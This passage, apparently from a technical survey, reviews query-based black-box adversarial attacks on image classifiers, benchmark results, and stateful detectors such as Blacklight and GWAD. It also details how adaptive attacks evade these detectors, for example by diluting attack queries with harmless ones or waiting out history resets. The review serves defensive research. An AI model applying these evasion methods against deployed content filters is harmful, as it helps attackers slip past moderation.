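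The detector's provider expects customers to send explicit images and charges the same for every query. To estimate the cost on a social network, Debenedetti and colleagues used Meta's published rules from 2023. Users were banned from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and could lose their account after further violations. They could also put 1,000 photographs in a single album. From figures like these, the researchers estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

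If the attacker abandoned each account after seven violations, the ordinary RayS attack would take 25 accounts per image and the modified one 12. HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries in the laboratory test would take 137 accounts. These estimates assume that the network doesn't link the accounts to one another.

An attacker can avoid most of this cost by not experimenting on the social network. One way is to query the provider's own interface instead, as Bhagoji and colleagues suggest. Another is to transfer an attack from a local model, though this would succeed less often. Training a substitute on the network's own answers would not avoid the cost, because the training set also needs flagged examples.

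### What practitioners and incident records show

Real attackers seem to have had easier options. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper written partly by staff of Meta and security companies, argues that attackers mostly guess or follow rules of thumb. It quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable signature costs attackers more than the optimisation does. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when many attacks that are more common already get past its detectors.

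The paper's account of Facebook's spam defences also casts doubt on the assumption that each query gets a clear answer. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues describe several layers of filters. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale activity such as repeated queries, and few posts reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The final decision depends on several layers and may come after a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell which change caused it.

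Intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic for attacks, may give outsiders no answer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that these detectors are not designed for outsiders to query. It considers simple changes made without feedback the most practical attack on them.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also carried out the phishing detector study described at the start, which found cropped and blurred images. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples, and most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in its training data.

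This evidence is incomplete because successful evasions may go unnoticed, and companies have little reason to publish those they discover. A blurred image on a finished page also doesn't show whether the attacker tried other versions first. An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still use random search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tests random changes and keeps the best.

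In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, without an algorithm. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so using fewer queries may have taken more time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none included human labour.

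The best-documented cases of automated attacks come from security teams testing their own or other companies' products. An early collection of incidents, the *Case Studies Page*, describes how one team queried a public version of a model and built a system that kept altering an image until the model misclassified it. The team then used the image against the product. This is close to the basic loop, except that the trials did not run on the product.

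In other cases, testers used queries mainly to check adversarial examples they had already made. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a testing team that had obtained the model and its data made adversarial examples offline, then confirmed through the live interface that they worked. In another case on PromptRiskDB, researchers evaded an antimalware product with files they had made for a substitute model.

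The collection grew into *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still maintains. It rates each technique by how far it has got in practice. The July 2026 edition rates black-box optimisation, which covers the automated attacks described here, as "Demonstrated", along with white-box and transfer attacks. Manual modification, in which a person alters an input by trial and error, has the higher rating of "Realized", for techniques seen in real attacks.

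## Query counts on common benchmarks, and attacks helped by substitute models, from 2019

From 2019, researchers combined substitute models with direct queries to the target to reduce the number of queries. The attacker can use the substitute to produce a starting image or to choose which directions to try, and can retrain it on the target's outputs.

### Trying a local example first

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), Suya, Chi, Evans and Tian made an adversarial example for a local model and submitted it to the target. If it failed, they started a direct attack from that example instead of the original image. They also tuned the local models on the target's outputs and prioritized the images that looked most promising. This suits an attacker who needs some successes from a large batch rather than one particular image.

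Even a poor substitute can save queries this way. Suppose a direct attack takes q queries on average and a share p of the local examples transfer. If the attacker tries one local example first and attacks directly only when it fails, the average cost is

1 + (1 − p)q.

This is less than q whenever p is greater than 1/q. If a direct attack takes 200 queries, a transfer rate above 0.5% is enough to meet this condition, ignoring the effort of obtaining the substitute.

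Suya and colleagues used this idea in their survey to check a claim about ODS-RGF, a newer attack that takes its trial directions from local models. Its designers had compared it with the Square Attack, which had no local models. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four local models, trying transferred examples first and running the attack only on the images where those failed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
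|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

An average of 117 queries implies, by the formula above, that about 95% of the images needed no direct attack, assuming the rest were of ordinary difficulty. Most of the reduction in queries therefore came from transfer rather than a better search.

Substitutes also reduced the queries needed to attack a commercial service. In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), Juuti, Atli and Asokan report about 500 queries for an attack on Google Cloud Vision, compared with about 20,000 in earlier work. The earlier figure is close to the minimum of 22,500 estimated above for the attack by Ilyas and colleagues. At 200 queries a minute, the reduction would cut the time from 100 minutes to two and a half. Juuti and colleagues also found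 that the methods that used the fewest queries succeeded less often. An attacker who could switch between methods did best.

### Choosing better directions

A substitute whose examples don't transfer can still be useful if its gradient roughly resembles the target's. As explained earlier, random directions give a poor estimate when an image has many pixel values. With n directions and d pixel values, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is only about √(n/d). To match a substitute gradient with similarity c, the attacker therefore needs about

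n = c²d

random directions. A similarity of 0.1 sounds poor, but matching it on Inception-v3 would take about 2,700 random directions, or 5,400 queries at two per direction. With the substitute, the attacker computes the direction locally and needs only a query or two to check that following it helps.

Some substitute gradients point the wrong way, so the attacks also test other directions. PRGF combines random directions with the substitute's gradient and uses the target's scores to estimate the true gradient. The Subspace Attack uses local models to choose a small set of directions and searches only among those. CG-Attack first learns from a local model which perturbations tend to work on a given image. During the attack, it keeps part of what it learned and adjusts the rest based on the target's outputs, because the two models may have different weaknesses.

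CISA applies this idea to label-only attacks. It starts from an example made on the substitute and reduces the perturbation step by step. The substitute's gradients guide these steps, and the attack adjusts their size based on earlier query results.

### Retraining on the target's answers

The attacker can also use the target's outputs to make the substitute more like the target. This takes the least work when the attacker adjusts only a few numbers. BASES makes adversarial examples that fool a weighted group of local models, then changes the weights based on the target's output. With 20 local models, for example, the attacker would adjust only 20 weights, however large the image.

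MCG changes more. It uses a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any image it receives. Zheng and colleagues describe three steps:

1. **Adapt the generator** to the image under attack.
2. **Retrain the substitute** on answers from current and earlier attacks, so that it imitates the target more closely.
3. **Attack the target** with the generator's perturbations, combined with an existing method such as the Square Attack.

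An attacker with no suitable data or local model would have to build a substitute from queries alone, which can take far more queries than the substitute saves. Suya and colleagues cite a method for copying CIFAR-10 classifiers without any training data that needs at least four million queries. On one CIFAR-10 network, MCG averaged about 40 fewer queries per image than the Square Attack. At that rate, the attacker would have to alter about 100,000 images to save as many queries as the copying used.

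### The BlackboxBench comparison

The original papers tested these attacks under different conditions, so their query counts are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query attacks under the same limits, 16 using scores and 13 using only labels. They used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The targets were six CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks, including five trained to resist attacks.

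The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03, and the ℓ2 budget was 3 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks up to 100,000. The target was the class in the middle of the network's ranking for that image, which made it a target of intermediate difficulty.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, MCG was the best score-based attack, closely followed by PRGF, and CISA was the best label-only attack. All three use a substitute model. Among score-based attacks without a substitute, the Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimating method. RayS was the best label-only random search.

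The table shows exact figures from the BlackboxBench leaderboard for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard's averages and medians cover only successful attacks. The last column gives total queries per successful attack, including queries from failed attacks, which are assumed to have used all 10,000 allowed. For a success rate s and a leaderboard average of m queries, the total is m + 10,000(1 − s)/s.

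| Attack | Feedback | Substitute | Success rate | Average queries | Median | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | scores | yes | 100% | 38 | 1 | 38 |
| SignHunter | scores | no | 100% | 152 | 68 | 152 |
| PPBA | scores | no | 99.1% | 65 | 16 | 156 |
| CG-Attack | scores | yes | 100% | 178 | 1 | 178 |
| Square Attack | scores | no | 98.6% | 79 | 26 | 221 |
| PRGF | scores | yes | 100% | 244 | 1 | 244 |
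| Bandit | scores | no | 98.8% | 156 | 63 | 278 |
| NES | scores | no | 99.8% | 395 | 190 | 415 |
| Sign Flip | label | no | 100% | 203 | 120 | 203 |
| RayS | label | no | 100% | 512 | 339 | 512 |
| CISA | label | yes | 100% | 1,033 | 467 | 1,033 |
| Sign-OPT | label | no | 96% | 1,803 | 1,560 | 2,220 |
| HopSkipJump | label | no | 91% | 1,906 | 1,025 | 2,895 |

MCG is clearly first here too, but several other rankings change. PPBA, a random search that uses only broad wave patterns, beats the Square Attack on both success rate and average queries. Sign Flip, which randomly reverses parts of the perturbation while shrinking it, needs a fifth as many queries as CISA, so using a substitute doesn't guarantee the lowest query count. CISA does lead under the ℓ2 norm, averaging 256 queries compared with 487 for the next best attack.

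On CIFAR-10, PRGF's median was one query because the first example transferred on at least half of the images. The other images must have averaged at least 486 queries to bring the overall average to 244.

The leaderboard appears to contain some entry errors, so small differences on it deserve little weight. It lists an average of 126,788 queries for one targeted attack, although the limit was 100,000. It also lists exactly the same average, median and success rate for two attacks tested under different norms.

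### Images and networks that resist longest

On some images, every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries. When Zheng and colleagues plotted the network's decisions around such images, the boundary was usually far away. Images that were easy to attack lay close to boundaries with several other classes. This is consistent with how an untargeted attack works, since it only has to cross one boundary. But each plot shows only a flat slice through a space with more than 100,000 dimensions, so the nearest boundary may lie in a direction the plot leaves out.

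Distance explains only part of this, since a white-box attack may succeed quickly on an image where NES fails. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the white-box attacker's exact gradients, which NES has to estimate.

Query counts varied widely between images, even within a class, but averages over 1,000 images were stable. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets with one photograph per class, and the attacks ranked in the same order on each set. Much of the work on commercial services tested only a few chosen images, so its results could depend on which images were chosen.

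Attacks succeeded less often when Zheng and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs. A smaller image has fewer pixel values to change, so the attacker has fewer directions in which to search for a nearby decision boundary.

ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 generally resisted query attacks longest, but Inception-v3 was about as resistant to some attacks, including Sign-OPT and the bandit attack, so the ranking depends partly on the attack.

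Adversarial training lowered success rates on CIFAR-10, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Against one adversarially trained network, the leaderboard lists success rates of 53.4% for the Square Attack and 95.6% for MCG. Zheng and colleagues list this network's accuracy on unaltered images as 60.75%, compared with 89.69% for another adversarially trained network of the same design. The lower number looks like accuracy under a white-box attack, entered in the wrong place. If so, white-box attacks at about the same ε fooled the network on at most 39% of the images, and it would be very surprising for black-box attacks to fool it on so many more. MCG's targeted attacks on the same network succeeded on only 17.4% of images.

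### What the averages hide

Averaging queries over only the successful attacks can make a resistant network look easy to attack. ZO-signSGD, which estimates the signs of the gradient, averaged 596 queries on the ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 under the ℓ2 budget, with a 99.5% success rate. On the adversarially trained network, its success rate fell to 17.2%, but it averaged only 400 queries because it succeeded only on the easiest images. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the total per success rises from about 650 queries on the ordinary network to about 48,500 on the adversarially trained one.

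When Zheng and colleagues compared network designs, they partly corrected for this by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. For ZO-signSGD, that gives about 600 for the ordinary network and 2,300 for the resistant one. This puts the two networks in the right order, but the gap between them is still far too small because the calculation leaves out queries spent on failed attacks.

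The norm and the perturbation budget can matter as much as the choice of attack. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the Square Attack averaged 79 queries under the ℓ∞ budget and 586 under the ℓ2 budget. On ImageNet, its success rate rose from 31% at an ℓ∞ budget of one brightness level to 100% at 32 levels. MCG also reached 31% at one level, so it had no visible advantage in success rate from its substitute model there. Many images may have no adversarial example within such a small budget.

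A ranking can also reflect what the attacker knew beforehand. Suya and colleagues sorted attacks by the feedback they used, how much data the attacker had, and how closely that data matched the target's training data. In their survey, every attack that used ready-made substitutes to save queries had substitutes trained on the same kind of data as the target. Real attackers are more likely to have plenty of somewhat similar data, a case the survey found almost no one had studied. *TransferBench*, a framework for testing attacks that use groups of local models, likewise argues that earlier tests were biased because they neglected the choice of local models and robust targets, and didn't check whether querying the target was necessary. That check is especially relevant to the attacks in the table with a median of 1 query.

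The result can also depend on the number of queries allowed. In the top-score test described at the start, Suya and colleagues used an adapted Square Attack, and Sign Flip was the label-only attack that mostly beat it. They report success rates of over 30% for their attack and 20% for the best label-only attack, apparently both at 10,000 queries. If so, the top score helped early on, and Sign Flip overtook their attack later. An attack that receives every score almost always succeeds with the same number of queries.

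The advantage of seeing scores was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Sign Flip succeeded on every image, though it needed 2.6 times as many queries as the Square Attack in untargeted attacks and 3.4 times as many in targeted ones. Hiding the scores of a small classifier may therefore slow an attack without stopping it.

Query counts also exclude the time spent on the attacker's computer. Suya and colleagues found that the ranking of query attacks can change when local running time is limited, and they recommend reporting both query counts and local running time. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* and MCG involve retraining local models, which a plain random search avoids.

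Benchmark results may also not carry over to commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites recent studies reporting success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacks were less effective in its direct tests on cloud services, and it attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency.

### How few queries could be enough

Benchmarks show how many queries known attacks need, but a better attack might need fewer. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for the minimum number of queries that any attack needs to do about as well as the best white-box attack. Their lower bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundary, which measures how uncertain the boundary's position is before the attacker starts.

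A simpler counting argument shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose the target is one of many equally likely classifiers, and no single perturbation fools more than a share α of them. With Q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can receive at most 2^Q different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final perturbation. The probability of success is therefore at most 2^Q · α. To succeed with probability P, the attacker needs at least

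Q = log₂(P/α)

queries. If each perturbation fools at most one classifier in a million, an even chance of success takes at least 19 queries. If one perturbation fools half of them, the bound is zero, and the attacker can simply submit that perturbation.

A good substitute has the same effect, because it rules out many of the possible classifiers before the first query, so MCG can have a median of 1 query without contradicting any lower bound. Scores also weaken the bound, because a list of precise scores can distinguish far more possibilities than a yes-or-no answer.

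Głuch and Urbanke worked out specific guarantees for two classical learning algorithms on artificial tasks, and the results suggest that some algorithms are inherently harder to attack with few queries. They don't give a minimum number of queries for a network such as ResNet-50 on photographs, where no one knows the entropy of the boundary. The bound also applies only to attackers who must match the best white-box attack, so an attacker who needs just one misclassified image may succeed with fewer queries.

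## Detecting attacks from the stream of queries, from 2019

An attacker's trial queries on one image resemble each other far more than ordinary queries do. *Blacklight* ran eight query attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together, in ℓ2 distance, than randomly paired ordinary images. A stateful detector uses this difference by storing past queries and flagging new ones that resemble them.

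*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts that such detectors share. A feature extractor reduces each query to a compact description, and a store holds the descriptions of earlier queries. The detector compares the new description with the stored ones and, if they are too similar, rejects the query or bans the account that sent it.

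### Counting near neighbours within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. It keeps a separate history for each account and handles a query in four steps:

1. **Encode.** A neural network, the encoder, reduces the image to a code of 256 numbers.
2. **Compare.** The detector finds the 50 nearest codes in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
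3. **Decide.** If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query.
4. **Act.** The provider clears the history and bans the account, either at once or after a random delay.

With E(x) for the code of image x, and x₁ to x₅₀ for the nearest stored images, the average in step 2 is

D(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖.

Comparing pixels directly would be easy to evade, because a small rotation or shift changes many pixel values while the picture stays much the same. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images, minimising

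‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖²).

Here a and a′ are two versions of one picture, while b and c are different pictures. The first term pulls the codes of a and a′ together. The second pushes the codes of b and c apart only while the distance between them is less than m.

They set the threshold so that a random stream of CIFAR-10 training images would trigger an alarm on 0.1% of queries. The label-only version of NES then triggered an average of 6,377 detections per adversarial example over 325,200 queries, and the Boundary Attack triggered 288 over 14,720. Both are about one detection per 51 queries. This is the highest possible rate, because the detector needs 50 stored neighbours and the provider clears the history after each detection.

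Both attacks still succeeded on every image, because the attacker could continue from a new account after each ban. The protection therefore depends on the price of an account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who disguised each query. The most effective disguise, learned by a neural network, reduced detections to 97 but also lowered the attack's success rate to 76%. A detector that compared pixels instead of codes caught this attack only 12 times.

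Faster attacks have made the 51-query minimum a serious weakness. When Feng and colleagues tested this detector on CIFAR-10 in 2023, the Square Attack needed an average of two accounts, SurFree three and HopSkipJump 21. Each attack succeeded on at least 98% of images.

### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

Blacklight keeps one record for all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. It also compares queries by hashing, which is much faster than measuring distances to every stored code:

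1. **Quantise.** Add a secret random number, the salt, to each pixel value, and round the result down to a multiple of 50. Most small changes disappear in the rounding.
2. **Hash.** Lay the values out in one long row and take every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for ImageNet. A one-way hash function converts each run into a number that does not reveal the original values.
3. **Select.** Keep the 50 highest hash values as the image's fingerprint.
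4. **Compare.** Reject the query if it shares more than 25 of these values with any one earlier fingerprint.

With brightness levels from 0 to 255, the quantised value in step 1 is

Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the salt for a pixel is 30, brightness levels of 100 and 103 both give 2, while a level of 121 gives 3.

The runs overlap, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values has 3,053 runs. Each value belongs to at most 20 runs, so changing one value alters at most 0.7% of the hashes. Late in a Square Attack on an ImageNet photograph, the squares are 3 by 3 pixels, or 27 values. Changing them alters at most 1,350 of 150,479 hashes, or 0.9%, so each query has almost the same fingerprint as the one before it.

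The table shows *Blacklight*'s results for targeted attacks on ImageNet. Block flipping is the attack by Moon and colleagues. QEBA and Policy-Driven are variants of HopSkipJump, and SurFree is a label-only attack that searches over directions without estimating a gradient.

| Attack | Success without detector | Average queries without detector | Queries before detection | Attack queries flagged |
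|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| NES, labels only | 20% | 63,492 | 2 | 98.2% |
| Block flipping | 93% | 11,304 | 2 | 99.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| QEBA | 100% | 10,293 | 6 | 98.3% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 10,368 | 8 | 99.1% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded, even though the attacker kept trying for up to 100,000 queries. On the three datasets of smaller images, Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the Boundary Attack's queries, but this was enough to stop it.

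Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1% in the standard tests. With a million stored queries, it took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 50 milliseconds to classify it. The detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner would have taken 12 seconds per query to search a million queries pooled from all accounts.

### How adaptive attacks changed the results

An attacker can tell whether a query was too similar to an earlier one by whether the detector rejects it. Feng and colleagues used this information to make later queries less alike while keeping them useful to the attack. The next table shows the adapted attacks' results against Blacklight on 100 images per dataset. The query counts are averages for successful attacks.

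| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, targeted | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack, untargeted | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA, targeted | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree, untargeted | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

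The original versions of these attacks, which stopped at the first rejection, never succeeded. Blacklight's designers had also tested attackers who knew how it worked. Those attackers succeeded on at most 25% of images, and on none after the designers added the salt. Their attempts to avoid detection changed the queries so much that the answers no longer helped the attack.

Blacklight still gave some protection on ImageNet, where the adapted HopSkipJump failed on half of the images. It also made attacks more expensive, but Feng and colleagues estimated that this added no more than about $18 per image at the prices of commercial services. Changing the detector's settings helped little. A stricter threshold raised false positives on small photographs from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the adapted Square Attack succeeded 95% of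 the time against Blacklight combined with PIHA, a detector that uses a hash designed to stay similar when a picture changes slightly.

### Attacks without repeated images

*You Only Query Once* (Willmott and colleagues, 2021) presented an attack that queries each image only once. It uses the answers for many different images to build a single perturbation that works on many inputs. Because no query is a near copy of another, a detector that looks for similar images finds no matches. However, the attacker needs a large supply of images and cannot tailor the perturbation to a particular one.

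*Blacklight* tested one attack that searches for a single change to apply to many inputs, the Sparse-RS patch attack, and detected it every time. This doesn't show whether *Blacklight* could detect an attack that never repeats an image.

Other attacks finish before the detector has many queries to compare. The unmodified Square Attack fooled a PIHA-protected ImageNet network on 28% of images, averaging three queries per success. An adversarial example transferred from a substitute model may need only one query. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore suggested combining their detector with adversarial training on examples made for several other models. In their test, this reduced the error rate on one set of transferred examples from 73.8% to 14.4%, but almost doubled the error rate on ordinary images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

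### Comparing the changes between queries

Later detectors checked for patterns across a whole sequence of queries instead of one close match. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) uses the cosine similarity between successive changes δᵢ₋₁ and δᵢ, where δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ is the i-th query.

Some attacks give this measure a characteristic value. When HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's normal, it queries x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the three directions have equal length and are almost at right angles. The changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. If each direction has length 1, the dot product of the changes is −1 and each change has length √2, so the cosine is

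−1 / (√2 × √2) = −0.5.

NES sends paired queries, x + u₁ and x − u₁, followed by x + u₂. The changes between consecutive queries are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂. Their dot product is −2 and their lengths are 2 and √2, so their cosine similarity is −0.707. Park and colleagues observed both values in recorded attacks. By the same reasoning, unrelated photographs should also average about −0.5, but their values vary much more because some pairs of photographs differ far more than others.

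The detector, GWAD, sorts the last 256 values into a histogram and passes it to a small neural network trained on ordinary traffic and six attacks. It recognised at least 99.4% of the attack sequences in the main tests. The adaptation by Feng and colleagues makes queries less alike but keeps the pattern of changes. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA all failed against GWAD even with this adaptation. The adapted Square Attack succeeded on 5% of images, compared with 96% against Blacklight.

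GWAD's main weakness is that unrelated queries can hide an attack. It detected every attack when 1.5 harmless queries were mixed in for each attack query, but almost none when there were ten. On a busy service, other customers' queries would have the same effect unless the provider separated queries by account. Park and colleagues added a filter that removes queries unlike any recent one, which restored detection to more than 99%. GWAD also needs 258 queries to collect a full histogram, and many Square Attacks succeed with fewer.

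### Tracing how queries descend from one another

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a minimum. An attack forms a growing tree, as batches of trial queries branch from each new version of the image. Ordinary queries mostly stay separate or form small groups.

The detector adds up the similarities along all the links in a group. Suppose an attacker keeps each query's similarity to its nearest predecessor at 0.4, below a simple detector's threshold of 0.5. After 100 queries, the group has 99 links and a total of 39.6, while two ordinary images linked by a similarity of 0.3 have a total of only 0.3. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a neural network then examines their shape to remove false alarms.

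Li and colleagues tested six adapted attacks on four datasets. The average success rate was 4.08% against the detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The detector caught attacks after about 20 queries, with an average false-positive rate of 0.04%. The adapted Square Attack did best, succeeding on 20% of CIFAR-10 images. Some of those attacks needed fewer than ten queries, while the detector examines only groups of more than 15.

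In the same study, Blacklight flagged only 3% of the unadapted Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet and 5% of SurFree's, compared with 95% and 98% in its designers' tests. The designers tested targeted versions of the attacks, while Li and colleagues tested untargeted ones, which may explain part of the difference. A high detection rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a high rate in another, even with the same attack and dataset.

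### Watching how the scores change

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use the classifier's scores as a second check. During an attack, the original class's score tends to drift because the attacker builds each query on earlier answers. Stills from a fixed camera may be as similar to one another as an attacker's queries, but Lee and colleagues expected the stills' scores to vary without a trend.

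Their detector first collects similar queries with a randomised version of Blacklight's hashing. Once it has at least 15, it applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether scores close together in the sequence are correlated:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ² / (n − k).

Here n is the number of scores, ρₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart, and the sum covers the chosen values of k. The detector raises an alarm if a Q at least that large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. If there are 15 scores and the detector compares only neighbouring ones, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.56, which has a probability of about 1% and raises an alarm. A correlation of 0.3 gives Q = 1.64, which has a probability of about 20% and doesn't raise one.

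The detector by Lee and colleagues correctly classified all 100 attack sequences and all 300 harmless ones on each of two datasets. Blacklight also caught every attack, but on CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged all 100 sequences of camera stills. Lee and colleagues' detector needs only the provider's own record of the scores, so it could protect a service that returns nothing but labels. It might still mistake a gradually changing scene, such as a street at dusk, for an attack.

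When attackers used the adaptation by Feng and colleagues, neither HopSkipJump nor the Boundary Attack succeeded within 50,000 queries on any of the 20 images tested per dataset. No successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 17%. The test also did not include the Square Attack, which did best against the two previous detectors.

### The new detectors under a different attack

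In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Ali, Azad and colleagues retested three detectors whose designers had reported strong resistance to the 2023 adaptation. These were Park and colleagues' detector, Li and colleagues' detector, and AdvQDet. AdvQDet uses an encoder trained to give altered versions of an image nearly the same code, and it usually detects an attack after about three queries.

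Ali and colleagues found that the first two detectors were vulnerable to attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, a setting their designers had barely tested. Park and colleagues' detector did poorly even against the unmodified Square Attack, which was not among the six attacks used to train it. AdvQDet resisted existing ℓ∞ attacks, so Ali and colleagues designed a new attack that used a different way to make queries less alike. The new attack succeeded on 39% of images at ε = 0.05, the budget in AdvQDet's original tests. Its success rate rose to 54% at ε = 0.07 and 75.5% at ε = 0.09.

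The last figure counts an image as fooled if any of 22 separate attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success on every image, a chance of about 6% would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.94²² is 74%. A detector can therefore stop most attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Adding random changes to the inputs before classification lowered the success rates by up to 26.5%.

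### Detection against false alarms

A detector could catch more attacks by flagging queries that are less similar to each other, but it would also flag more ordinary queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of feature extractors. They also analysed how the trade-off affects an attack's progress.

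A simplified example shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose the detector gives each query a similarity score. Scores for ordinary queries follow a bell curve, and scores for attack queries follow another with the same spread but a higher average. To keep false positives at 0.1%, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations above the average for ordinary queries.

| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Attack queries detected at 0.1% false positives |
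|---|---|
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 2 | 14% |

When the gap is three standard deviations, catching 97% of attack queries would mean flagging about 14% of ordinary ones. An attacker can narrow the gap by making queries less alike, but then learns less about how the classifier behaves near any one image. For example, NES typically needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 1,540 when adapted to evade Blacklight.

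The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare attacks are. Li and colleagues' detector flagged an average of 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of ordinary ones. In their tests, one query in 100 belonged to an attack, and at that rate about 96% of flagged queries are real attacks. If only one in 100,000 belongs to an attack, the share falls to about 2%. Wrongly banning a customer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one query, which is one reason Blacklight rejects queries instead of closing accounts.

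Video is especially difficult because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The published false-positive rates for Blacklight on video differ widely:

- 1.74% on a collection of YouTube face videos, in its designers' test
- 31.68% on 100 videos from the same collection, in the test by Li and colleagues, whose own detector flagged 0.23%
- 25.47% on successive film frames, in the test by Park and colleagues, whose own detector flagged 17.99%

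The Blacklight paper first removed exact duplicates, but these made up less than 6% of the frames, too few to explain the gap between the first two results.

### Storage and resets

Detectors eventually have to delete old queries. Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes per million queries. Its designers cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook, and a service receiving that many would need about 600 gigabytes for each day of history. Keeping queries for longer can also raise the false-positive rate, because each new image could match more stored ones.

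An attacker can exploit the deletions by pausing after a rejection and continuing once the provider has cleared the record. *Blacklight* estimated that, with daily resets, the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would take 1,092 days this way. But that estimate assumes the attacker continues a single attack across resets. An attacker who instead starts again with different random choices after each reset, as Ali and colleagues suggest, could make 22 attempts in about three weeks.

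## Altering the scores a classifier returns, from 2021

A provider can also answer every query but return misleading scores. A score-based attacker misled by the reported margin may keep changes that hurt the attack and discard ones that help it. Unlike a stateful detector, this defence needs no record of past queries and never blocks a customer.

### Random noise on the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, had proposed the same idea a few months earlier. The attacker wants to know how a step t changes the margin, M(x + t) − M(x), but the returned scores give

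M(x + t + νv₁) − M(x + νv₂),

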